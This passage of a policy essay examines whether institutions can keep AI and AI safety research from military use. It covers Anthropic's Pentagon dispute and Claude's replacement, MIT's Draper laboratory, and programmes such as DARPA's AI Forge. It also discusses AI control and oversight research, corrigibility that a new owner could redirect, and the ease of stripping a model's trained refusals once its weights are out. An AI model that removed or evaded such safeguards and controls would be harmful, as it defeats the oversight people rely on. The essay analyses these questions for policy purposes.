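Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but an officer would understandably not want to phone a company in the middle of an operation. A limit with no exceptions would have been simpler for both sides.

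The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, a day after the Pentagon's deadline, showed that a supplier may know little about how the military uses its AI. The US military confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Newsweek reported in November that one strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Palantir's targeting system, Maven, reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike, according to The Next Web. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

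If a person approved the target, Claude could have helped to choose it without breaching either prohibition. Lethal autonomous warfare, as the D.C. Circuit described it, means the model identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the weapon. A system that suggests 1,000 targets a day for people to approve doesn't fit that description, however little time they have for each one. So Anthropic's limit may have held in Iran while still allowing AI to help choose targets.

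### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

At least one company has cut off some services to a military customer. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled a set of services, including some cloud storage and AI services, for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere.

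Microsoft could do this because the data were on its own servers. Anthropic could not have done the same to the Pentagon, even if it had been certain of a breach.

But Microsoft didn't discover the problem through hosting alone. That May, it had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said it had found no evidence of a breach. It began the second review only after the newspaper's report, and Smith said the reviewers looked at Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's content, for privacy reasons. A company that promises not to read its customers' data gives up much of the monitoring that hosting makes possible, and then depends on journalists or insiders to learn how its services are used.

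Israel's defence ministry also had less power over its supplier, because it couldn't shut Microsoft out of the company's largest market, as the Pentagon could threaten to do to Anthropic. Microsoft also kept the conflict small by continuing the rest of its business with Israel, including its cybersecurity work.

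## Whether the military gets the work elsewhere

The Israeli unit that lost Microsoft's services could look for another cloud company. OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

The replaceability argument generalises from cases like this. If another supplier steps in, a refusal changes only who does the work. The argument that charters are powerless depends on the research being published, so it leaves open whether an institution could restrict military use by withholding its staff's time, its data or an unreleased model. The replaceability argument covers those too, because other suppliers also have staff, data and models.

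### Putting numbers on a refusal

"Somebody else will do it" can be true even if the refusal has an effect, because the replacement may come late, cost more or work less well. The share of the work's value that a refusal takes from an army is roughly:

loss = q + (1 − q) × (d/T + c)

- q is the chance that nobody replaces the refuser.
- d is the delay, in years, before the replacement delivers.
- T is the number of years for which the army would have used the work.
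- c is the share of the value that the army loses because the replacement costs more or works less well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the image-recognition group refuses to adapt its program to drone footage for the air force, which would have used the result for five years. There is a 5% chance that nobody else takes the contract. Otherwise a competitor delivers a program six months later that is worth 10% less. Six months is a tenth of the five years, so the expected loss is 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.24, and the air force loses about a quarter of the value. Most of this comes from the delay and the lower quality, not from the chance that nobody does the work.

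If the group has already published its code and weights, the competitor starts with a working program. If that cuts the chance of no replacement to 1%, the delay to one month and the loss of quality to 2%, the air force loses less than 5% of the value.

The expression leaves out what the replacement's engineers would otherwise be doing. If they leave another weapons project to take over this one, the army also loses some of the work on that project. This makes refusals more effective in a field with few qualified engineers.

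### MIT and the missile laboratory

In 1969 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed the guidance systems for the Apollo moon missions and the US Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's other large defence laboratory, accounted for almost 70% of the university's research spending that year, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*. Students and staff protested, above all against the Instrumentation Laboratory's work on Poseidon, a missile that could deliver several warheads to separate targets.

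The laboratory's own anniversary history tells what followed, in Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag (1998), *Draper at 25*:

1. In autumn 1969 MIT's executive committee decided against new work on systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons". It still allowed more general research with defence applications.
2. During a trial year, a committee checked the laboratory's proposals against the new rule. Doubts about the rule held up its bid to design the guidance for the Navy's next missile, Trident I.
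3. In May 1970 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced that the laboratory's programmes didn't comply and that MIT would give it up.
4. In 1971 the Navy put the laboratory in charge of Trident I guidance. It was still formally a division of MIT, with its own board.
5. On 1 July 1973 it became an independent non-profit company, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, and took all its government contracts with it.
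6. In 1979 the Navy deployed Trident I with Draper's guidance system.

MIT enforced its rule against one of its largest operations, the Draper laboratory, and most German universities with a civil clause can't show comparable enforcement. But the Navy kept the same engineers working on the same missiles. Morgan and his co-authors write that the separation had advantages, because the laboratory no longer needed the university's approval, could charge a fee on its contracts and cost the government less. Company historians have reason to describe a forced separation as a success, but the contracts and the missile are hard to dispute. Wiltshire reported in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that the laboratory's main business in 1980 was still guidance for strategic weapons.

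Many of the student activists wanted MIT to keep the laboratory and either limit its military research or redirect it to peaceful ends. This would probably have hurt the Navy more than MIT giving the laboratory up, because an experienced team was the hardest thing to replace, and the whole team left with the laboratory. But Johnson wasn't sure that MIT could find enough money to turn the laboratories towards civilian work, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Professors Vote* (1969). Charles Stark Draper, who had built the laboratory up since the 1930s, called MIT's review of it an "inquisition". The engineers could also have resigned and founded a company.

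### Seven months to replace Claude

In early March 2026 Claude was the only large AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon allowed 180 days, until 2 September, for removing Anthropic's products and exempted only critical work "where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

That month Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff and contractors for a report that Air Force Times published as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). They expected removing Claude to be slow and costly and thought it was better than the alternatives, and some were stalling in the hope of a settlement. According to the report, some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build parts of its Maven targeting system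 and would have to rebuild them. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war.

The move went faster than the contractor had estimated. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to the Korean news site iNews24, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned.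 Six days later Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

Michael and Sankar both have reasons to play down the disruption, since Michael wrote the case against Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven. "No operational impact" is hard to reconcile with analysts going back to Excel. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, pointed out that operators learn by trial and error which of a model's answers to double-check, so after a switch they may watch for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

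The evidence on quality is mixed. In March a contractor complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael said that by September Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. An anonymous official told Vincent they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

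In the expression, q was zero. The delay was also close to zero for most users, because the military kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran, while it prepared the replacements. The remaining burden was rebuilding software, retraining people and working more slowly for some months.

The Pentagon also chose to remove Anthropic, which hadn't refused to supply it. The case therefore shows the harm to an army of losing a supplier it already depends on, which is probably much greater than the harm of never having had that supplier. A university with a civil clause lacks this leverage because no army has built its systems around the university's help.

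A company can get leverage by supplying the military first, but by then it has already helped the military. Anthropic may also have helped its competitors. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) quotes Kahn as saying that Anthropic's early entry to the classified networks "paved the way for these other companies".

### One refusal among many suppliers

On 1 May the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

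Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons only the year before, so a refusal can also end when a supplier's management changes its mind. Smaller companies wanted the work too. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors were calling small defence AI firms within weeks of Anthropic's exclusion.

q depends heavily on the number of alternative suppliers. If each has a 50% chance of refusing a contract and decides independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 50% with one supplier, 12.5% with three, and about 0.4% with eight. With eight alternatives, the military would almost always find a willing supplier.

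The calculation changes if suppliers refuse together, because their decisions are no longer independent. OpenAI says several other leading AI companies broadly share its limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If all of them had insisted on those limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or rely on weaker suppliers and open-weight models. Instead, SecurityWeek reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

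A joint refusal is hard to keep up because the last company willing to sell can expect the whole contract. The refusal also has to include every kind of supplier that could do the work. The Japanese universities' boycott left out companies and public institutes, which kept applying. A company that has already released an open-weight model can't usefully join a later refusal.

A joint refusal therefore seems most likely to work when there are few possible suppliers, each can see what the others are doing, and none has released a good substitute. A small academic speciality might meet these conditions, but the market for general AI models doesn't.

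### Skills that are hard to find

The simplest reply to the replaceability argument is that some work has no ready substitute. Scarce skills raise all three terms in the expression, because a replacement is less likely, takes longer and does the job less well.

Anthropic's Mythos model, known for its hacking ability, is the best example. On 1 May, the day the Pentagon left Anthropic out of its new agreements, Michael said that the company was still a supply-chain risk but called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Amodei had discussed the model with senior officials at the White House in April (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The government could replace Claude as an assistant for analysts, but it had no equally good substitute for Mythos in cyberattack and defence.

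This kind of scarcity may not last, since other companies are working on the same abilities. It also gives a government more reason to apply pressure, as when Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. In a university group, people are more likely to be what is scarce, as they were at MIT's missile laboratory. The reply is therefore good for a group whose staff have skills that few others have, but poor for one that applies standard methods to new images.

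### Changing the terms for the next supplier

Another reply is that a refusal can matter even if the army replaces the refuser the same day, because the refusal may change what the replacement agrees to. The expression leaves out this effect because it includes only the value of one piece of work.

OpenAI's contract gives some support to this reply. As OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out, the Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes", but there are limits:

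- The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.
- The Pentagon may not intentionally use them for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that it buys.
- OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and has cleared staff involved.

OpenAI added the explicit language on surveillance on 2 March, days after announcing the deal. Scientific American attributes the change to a backlash among the public and OpenAI's own staff. The backlash would probably have been much smaller without Anthropic's dispute, so Anthropic's refusal seems to have improved its competitor's contract.

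How much it improved is less clear. The weapons clause mostly repeats existing prohibitions, though OpenAI says the contract fixes today's rules in place, so the Pentagon couldn't apply looser ones to OpenAI's models later. The technical terms are more substantial. OpenAI says it can check for itself whether the military keeps to the limits, which Anthropic couldn't do with Claude Gov. If that is right, the Pentagon replaced a supplier that couldn't monitor it with one that can.

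OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company. The Pentagon's announcement in May mentions no limit except the law, so it is unclear whether the other seven companies got those terms.

Anthropic's refusal also led the Pentagon to spread its work over several suppliers. The next company that objects to a contract term will be easier to replace than Anthropic was, and will know this when it negotiates. The refusal could therefore affect the next contract more than this one, but in the Pentagon's favour.

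### Answering for one's own part

The last reply is that even if the army loses nothing, an institution is still responsible for what it does and can't excuse itself by saying that someone else would have done it. Suppose a gang asks a locksmith to open a door for a burglary and has a second locksmith waiting. Most people would still blame the first locksmith for opening it.

The replaceability argument would also excuse too much. Each of the Pentagon's eight suppliers could say that the other seven would have done the work, so none would be responsible for what they make possible together.

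Defenders of the replaceability argument can answer that responsibility isn't the only consideration, because refusing can mean lost jobs, lost research money and perhaps a less careful replacement. If the image-recognition group would have trained the air force's program to ignore ambulances and its competitor won't, the group's refusal could leave people worse off. This is a serious objection when the group has good reason to believe it could keep the safeguard in place. But the argument is also convenient for anyone who wants the contract, so a group that accepts for this reason should be able to name the safeguard and say how it would know if the air force removed it.

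Someone who refuses for this reason only has to take no part themselves, whether or not the navy loses a missile. MIT didn't fully manage even that. In a single year in the late 1970s, more than 300 of its students worked, studied or did research at Draper, according to Wiltshire, and people with ties to MIT held a third of the seats on Draper's board.

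## What this means for AI safety institutions that publish openly

A university that does not want to work on military AI can turn down targeting contracts. An AI safety institution may never be offered one, because it studies how to keep AI systems under control and publishes its findings. But its published methods for keeping a model under its owner's control work for any owner, including an army.

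### Why safety research is dual use

An AI system is aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that better alignment in this sense can make deliberate misuse easier, because a person with harmful plans needs a system that carries them out reliably. They are writing about future AI that surpasses humans at nearly every mental task, but they think a milder version of the problem may already exist.

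The standard way of aligning language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones.
2. Developers train a second model to predict those choices.
3. They use the second model's scores to train the first one to give answers that people would prefer.

The steps are the same whoever compares the answers, so the model learns to suit a hospital if nurses choose and an air force if targeting officers choose. Constitutional AI, a later variant, gets its feedback from a language model instead of people. Its inventors acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems", as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment research, calls the methods "purpose-agnostic tools".

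Safety researchers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which can hinder military use. The appeals court in Washington treated Anthropic's trained restrictions as a security risk for that reason. But anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals with a little more training. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning people can later correct the systems' goals. A new owner could use corrigibility to redirect a system.

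Defence ministries can also use safety evaluations. If a safety institution tests how well a model plans an attack to learn how dangerous it is, a defence ministry can use the same results to judge how useful the model would be.

The best documented case is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the US government's AI testing centre and the National Science Foundation, a civilian funder. Its research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets 15 challenges in three fields, all standard subjects in AI safety, and civilian equivalents are easy to find.

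| Field | What DARPA wants | A civilian use of the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Tools that let operators trace why an AI agent took a series of actions | Finding out why a hospital's program overlooked a tumour |
| Control | Models that notice when they are unsure and ask a person; ways to correct an agent while it is running | An office assistant that asks before it deletes files |
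| Adversarial robustness | Systems that keep working when an enemy has tampered with their training data | A fraud detector that criminals try to mislead |

DARPA says that AI is entering "warfighting functions", where it has to meet strict certification standards and act faster than people can supervise. Companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no quick profit.

DARPA also pays arms makers for this kind of work. In its SABER programme, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems look for weaknesses in AI-enabled ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

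### Safer weapons or more weapons

Some people in the field welcome the military's interest. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a notice on the forum LessWrong, calls the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. Armies will use AI whether or not safety researchers help them. A targeting program that flagged a doubtful identification would give the officer a reason to check it. If the people who best understand how models fail refuse to help build such a program, less qualified people will.

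The opposing view is that safety research removes an obstacle to fielding weapons, and DARPA's statements support it. Describing its earlier Assured Autonomy programme, DARPA (2020) wrote that missing safety guarantees were "impeding" the broad deployment of learning systems in critical defence situations. On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA hypothesises that research in the three fields can speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. Successful research on reliability would also remove Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare.

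Both effects can happen at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army uses a targeting program 1,000 times and the program makes 20 grave mistakes, a rate of 2%. Research then halves that rate. If the army still uses the program 1,000 times, the program makes 10 mistakes. If the army trusts it more and uses it 3,000 times, the program makes 30. The research reduces the number of mistakes only if use less than doubles. This leaves out the mistakes officers would make without the program and the harm weapons do when they work as intended.

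The effect of publishing safety research depends a lot on whether a lack of reliability guarantees was holding the military back. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have been held back much from using AI as an assistant or to suggest targets, since it used Claude in a war and then put eight companies' AI on its classified networks. Safety research for these uses is probably a gain. Weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement are different, because doubts about their reliability are one of the main arguments against fielding them.

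AI Forge doesn't separate the two kinds of use. One of its challenges concerns systems that keep learning during operations, which an enemy could corrupt with false data. In its agenda, DARPA argues that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, although the research needed to secure these systems has not been done yet. At least on this point, DARPA has already decided that it wants the system and is asking researchers to make it safe enough to use.

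Safety work can also help armed forces field a weapon without making it safer. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones so that armed forces adopt AI sooner and at a lower standard. If that is right, an institution should be careful about who uses its name and test results, as well as its methods.

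### What the institutions have committed themselves to

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also announced that the institute would partner with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. DSIT, the ministry responsible for the institute, wrote in a letter to Parliament that the institute and the laboratory assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI together.

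The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence. This goes further than the official documents, which describe assessing risks. But a civilian-only charter would clearly not fit an institute with a defence laboratory as a partner.

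A ban on partners that do military work would also cut the AI Security Institute off from the companies whose models it tests. The institute has no legal power to demand models and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. OpenAI and Microsoft, which both have agreements with the Pentagon, help fund its Alignment Project, which supports outside researchers. According to the institute, the project has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications.

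The American counterpart, part of the US standards agency NIST, has closer ties to the military. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced in November 2024 that the institute would lead a group that included the defence department and the National Security Agency. The group's subjects included "conventional military capabilities". In June 2025 the commerce secretary turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its name recently changed to CAISSI, adding "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

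The center's mandate includes assessing adversaries' AI systems and developing tests with the defence department and the intelligence services (see NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and companies often gave it models with their safeguards reduced or removed (see NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The agreements announced there also support testing in classified environments.

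University centres have more freedom to choose. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked academic institutions what they could contribute to AI Forge. The responses don't show that any centre has taken money, but they suggest that few are put off by the funder. A non-profit will administer the forum that funds and manages the projects, so a centre could receive DARPA money under a contract that doesn't name DARPA. Similarly, Tübingen received intelligence money through a medical college in Houston.

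LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is independent of governments and universities. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded it to put safety before commercial interests. LawZero says that AI should be a "global public good", and it is developing AI that doesn't act on its own and could oversee AI agents that do. In its agenda, DARPA asks for automatic ways to correct agents while they run, so it would probably be interested in a working overseer.

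Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and he relies on LawZero's board to prevent this. A board can respond to cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But outsiders can't tell from the phrase "global public good" which requests the board would refuse.

Bengio may also have reasons not to want a strict civilian-only charter. His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* suggests a group of non-profit laboratories that would work on defending democracy and human rights and on protecting against rogue AI. A democratic government facing a rogue AI would probably involve its armed forces, and a laboratory with a rule like CERN's could not work on what those forces needed.

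### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Several people have proposed a "CERN for AI", in which countries would pool money and talent to develop AI. They mostly admire CERN's scale and give less attention to its ban on military work.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, includes a ban on military use, defining the project as one for "civilian rather than military purposes". The partners would first build secure chips and data centres, then work on safety, then develop AI far beyond human ability, and finally distribute smaller versions around the world.

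The project would be much less open than CERN. Brundage wants to protect the model's weights against theft by the most capable attackers, and he would test whether different groups of staff should know different parts of the method. He suggests the National Security Agency might regularly try to break in to check the defences, and admits there is a fine line between such help and "capture by the national security state". He would keep CERN's ban on military work but drop its duty to publish everything. That would restrict armies more than CERN does, because the project could withhold its model from them. But other countries would find it harder to check that the project was civilian.

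The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for a European version whose stated aim is AI that people can trust. An earlier report from the centre recommended openness "where responsible", security "where necessary" and partnerships with like-minded countries outside the EU. These principles concern who may join and what may be shared, and they could apply equally to a laboratory that worked for armies. The centre also cites the ARPA model, named after DARPA's predecessor, and credits it with GPS, which began as a US military system.

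*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites CERN and Airbus as precedents and proposes that member countries keep their sovereignty. Airbus also makes military aircraft, so the Airbus comparison doesn't imply a civilian-only institution. Of these proposals, only Brundage's makes civilian work part of the definition.

### One institute and four outputs

Suppose a non-profit institute with 40 researchers, funded by two foundations, has found a way to train AI agents to stop and ask a person when they are unsure. This is close to what DARPA wants from research on control. The institute is preparing a paper on the method, a set of tests, a trained model with open weights, and advice to its government on where to allow AI agents.

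Once the paper is published, a charter can only govern the institute's own conduct, such as taking military money for the research or fitting the method to a particular drone. A licence wouldn't cover the idea. The institute could offer the training as a hosted service and keep the method secret, but customers would have to hand over their models. Holding the paper back would work only until another group had the same idea, and meanwhile hospitals couldn't use the method and outsiders couldn't check that it worked, so the institute should probably publish.

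The tests are 500 simulated tasks, some of which an agent should interrupt to ask for help. A licence that banned military use would deter other safety groups, and non-profits around the world reuse the British institute's evaluation tools. An army would write its own tasks anyway, because its missions are different. Hosted access works better. A developer submits an agent, and the institute runs the tests and returns a score. Hosting also makes the tests more reliable, because developers can't train an agent on tasks they have never seen. DARPA lists contaminated tests among the reasons current evaluations predict performance badly.

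If the institute keeps the tasks private, outsiders can't check whether the tasks measure what it says they measure. The institute could publish the scoring method and 50 of the tasks, and show the rest to a few outside reviewers.

Hosting the tests would also let the institute refuse to score military systems. An army can copy the tests, but it can't give itself an independent verdict, which could help get a weapon certified. However, if the institute never tests military systems, it gives up the chance to warn publicly that one doesn't stop when it should, and such a warning could keep that system out of service.

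The trained model is easiest to misuse if the institute releases its weights, because anybody can then train it further or remove its safeguards. A licence that bans military use would run into the same problems as Meta's. Holding the weights back gains some time, but less than it used to. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A delay of four to seven months takes away about 7% to 12% of the model's value if an army would have used it for five years, and about 33% to 58% if it would have been out of date after one. But a small institute's model will rarely be as good as the best closed ones, so an army probably already has something better.

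Withholding the weights would affect other safety researchers more. They can look for ways around a model's safeguards just by exchanging messages with it, but they need access to its internal signals to study what happens inside it. The institute could publish the weights of a small version that shows how the method works but isn't good enough to run anything important. It could then host the full model and give selected researchers deeper access. It would need staff to run the service and choose the researchers, which would be a serious burden for an organisation of 40 people.

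A licence can't control how officials use advice, and if an institute withheld its advice, the government would decide without it. A charter can set who may ask for advice and whether the answer is public. Suppose the digital ministry asks whether AI agents are reliable enough to manage hospital supplies. The institute's answer would also help the defence ministry decide whether they are reliable enough to manage ammunition. The institute can't prevent this, but it can publish its advice so that everyone sees the warnings too, and it can decline to review particular military systems in private.

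Requiring publication would exclude some useful work. For example, a company that lends the institute an unreleased model without safeguards will have good reasons to want secrecy. The institute could agree to keep the dangerous details confidential if it can still publish that the test took place and who asked for it.

### What holding back would cost

Many safety researchers would object that this restraint slows their work and shuts out people who might find mistakes in it. The objection is a good one, partly because withholding research could hurt civilian users most. An army with a large budget can pay a contractor to rebuild a method from scratch, but a university group or a small hospital usually can't.

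Outside checking is also worth protecting. The American centre stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress began to ask why. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, officials were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Readers can't check whether this concern is justified while the reports stay secret. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* similarly complains that only suppliers can see evaluations of AI armaments.

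The invented institute can meet most of the objection by publishing by default and withholding only as an exception. It would state publicly what it is withholding, why, and when it will reconsider. Six months would be a reasonable limit for most things, given how quickly open-weight models catch up. In the example, it would withhold only the full model's weights and most of the test tasks, and let outside researchers examine both.

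This doesn't satisfy anyone who wants to keep safety research away from armies, because the only output the institute would publish in full is the paper, which is the most useful of the four to a competent army.

### What a usable charter needs

A charter can still govern what the institute does itself, and the failures at other institutions suggest five things that it needs.

**A stated test.** The word "peaceful" proved too vague in Tübingen and Bremen. The institute can't replace it with a use test, because nearly everything that makes AI agents reliable could help an army. It could ask three questions whose answers other people can check:

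1. Does any of the money come from armed forces or intelligence services, directly or through somebody else?
2. Does the project fit a method or model to a military system?
3. Can a military body delay or prevent publication?

A "yes" to any question would rule the project out. An AI Forge grant would fail on the first question if it included DARPA's money, even if a non-profit paid it out. The Alignment Project would need a closer look, because OpenAI, which helps fund it, also sells to the Pentagon. The charter should say that a company with military customers may fund civilian work, since otherwise the institute could hardly work with any large AI company. It should also say whether checking compliance with an arms control treaty counts as military work.

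Darmstadt leaves the first judgement on a project to the researcher, and Bremen's governing bodies learned of the Pentagon project too late. The institute could instead appoint a panel of three, one of them from outside, to decide within two weeks whether a project complies with its charter. Any employee should be able to refer a project to the panel, including a junior researcher who doesn't want to work on it.

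Institutions that publish openly could keep a public register of their funders and the requests they refuse. Incomplete records limited Bremen's review of its own contracts. The Alignment Project shows that a safety fund can name its funders. Refusals are harder to publish, because a company may not want anyone to know that it asked. The register could describe such a request in general terms, for example "a defence contractor asked for help with a surveillance system". It should also include enquiries that staff turned down informally, so that outsiders can see any deterrent effect.

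A professor who broke Bremen's clause risked little. A private institute can probably impose stronger sanctions by writing the rule into its employment contracts and ending projects that break it. The foundations that fund it could also make their grants repayable if it breaches its charter. That would let somebody outside the institute enforce the rule, though a foundation that changed its mind could drop the condition.

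The institute could make its civilian-only rule hard to amend, since Paderborn's senate and Google both weakened their own rules with little difficulty. It could require two votes held a year apart, publication of the proposed text before the first vote, and the consent of the foundations, much as CERN needs the consent of its member states. Research that began under the old rule would stay under it, so that nobody who joined a civilian project would end up working on a military one.

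A rule that is hard to change stays hard to change even when there is a good reason to change it. If the institute's own country were attacked, many of its staff might want to help without waiting a year. The founders could write in an exception for such a war, but they would have to say who decides that it has begun and when the exception ends.
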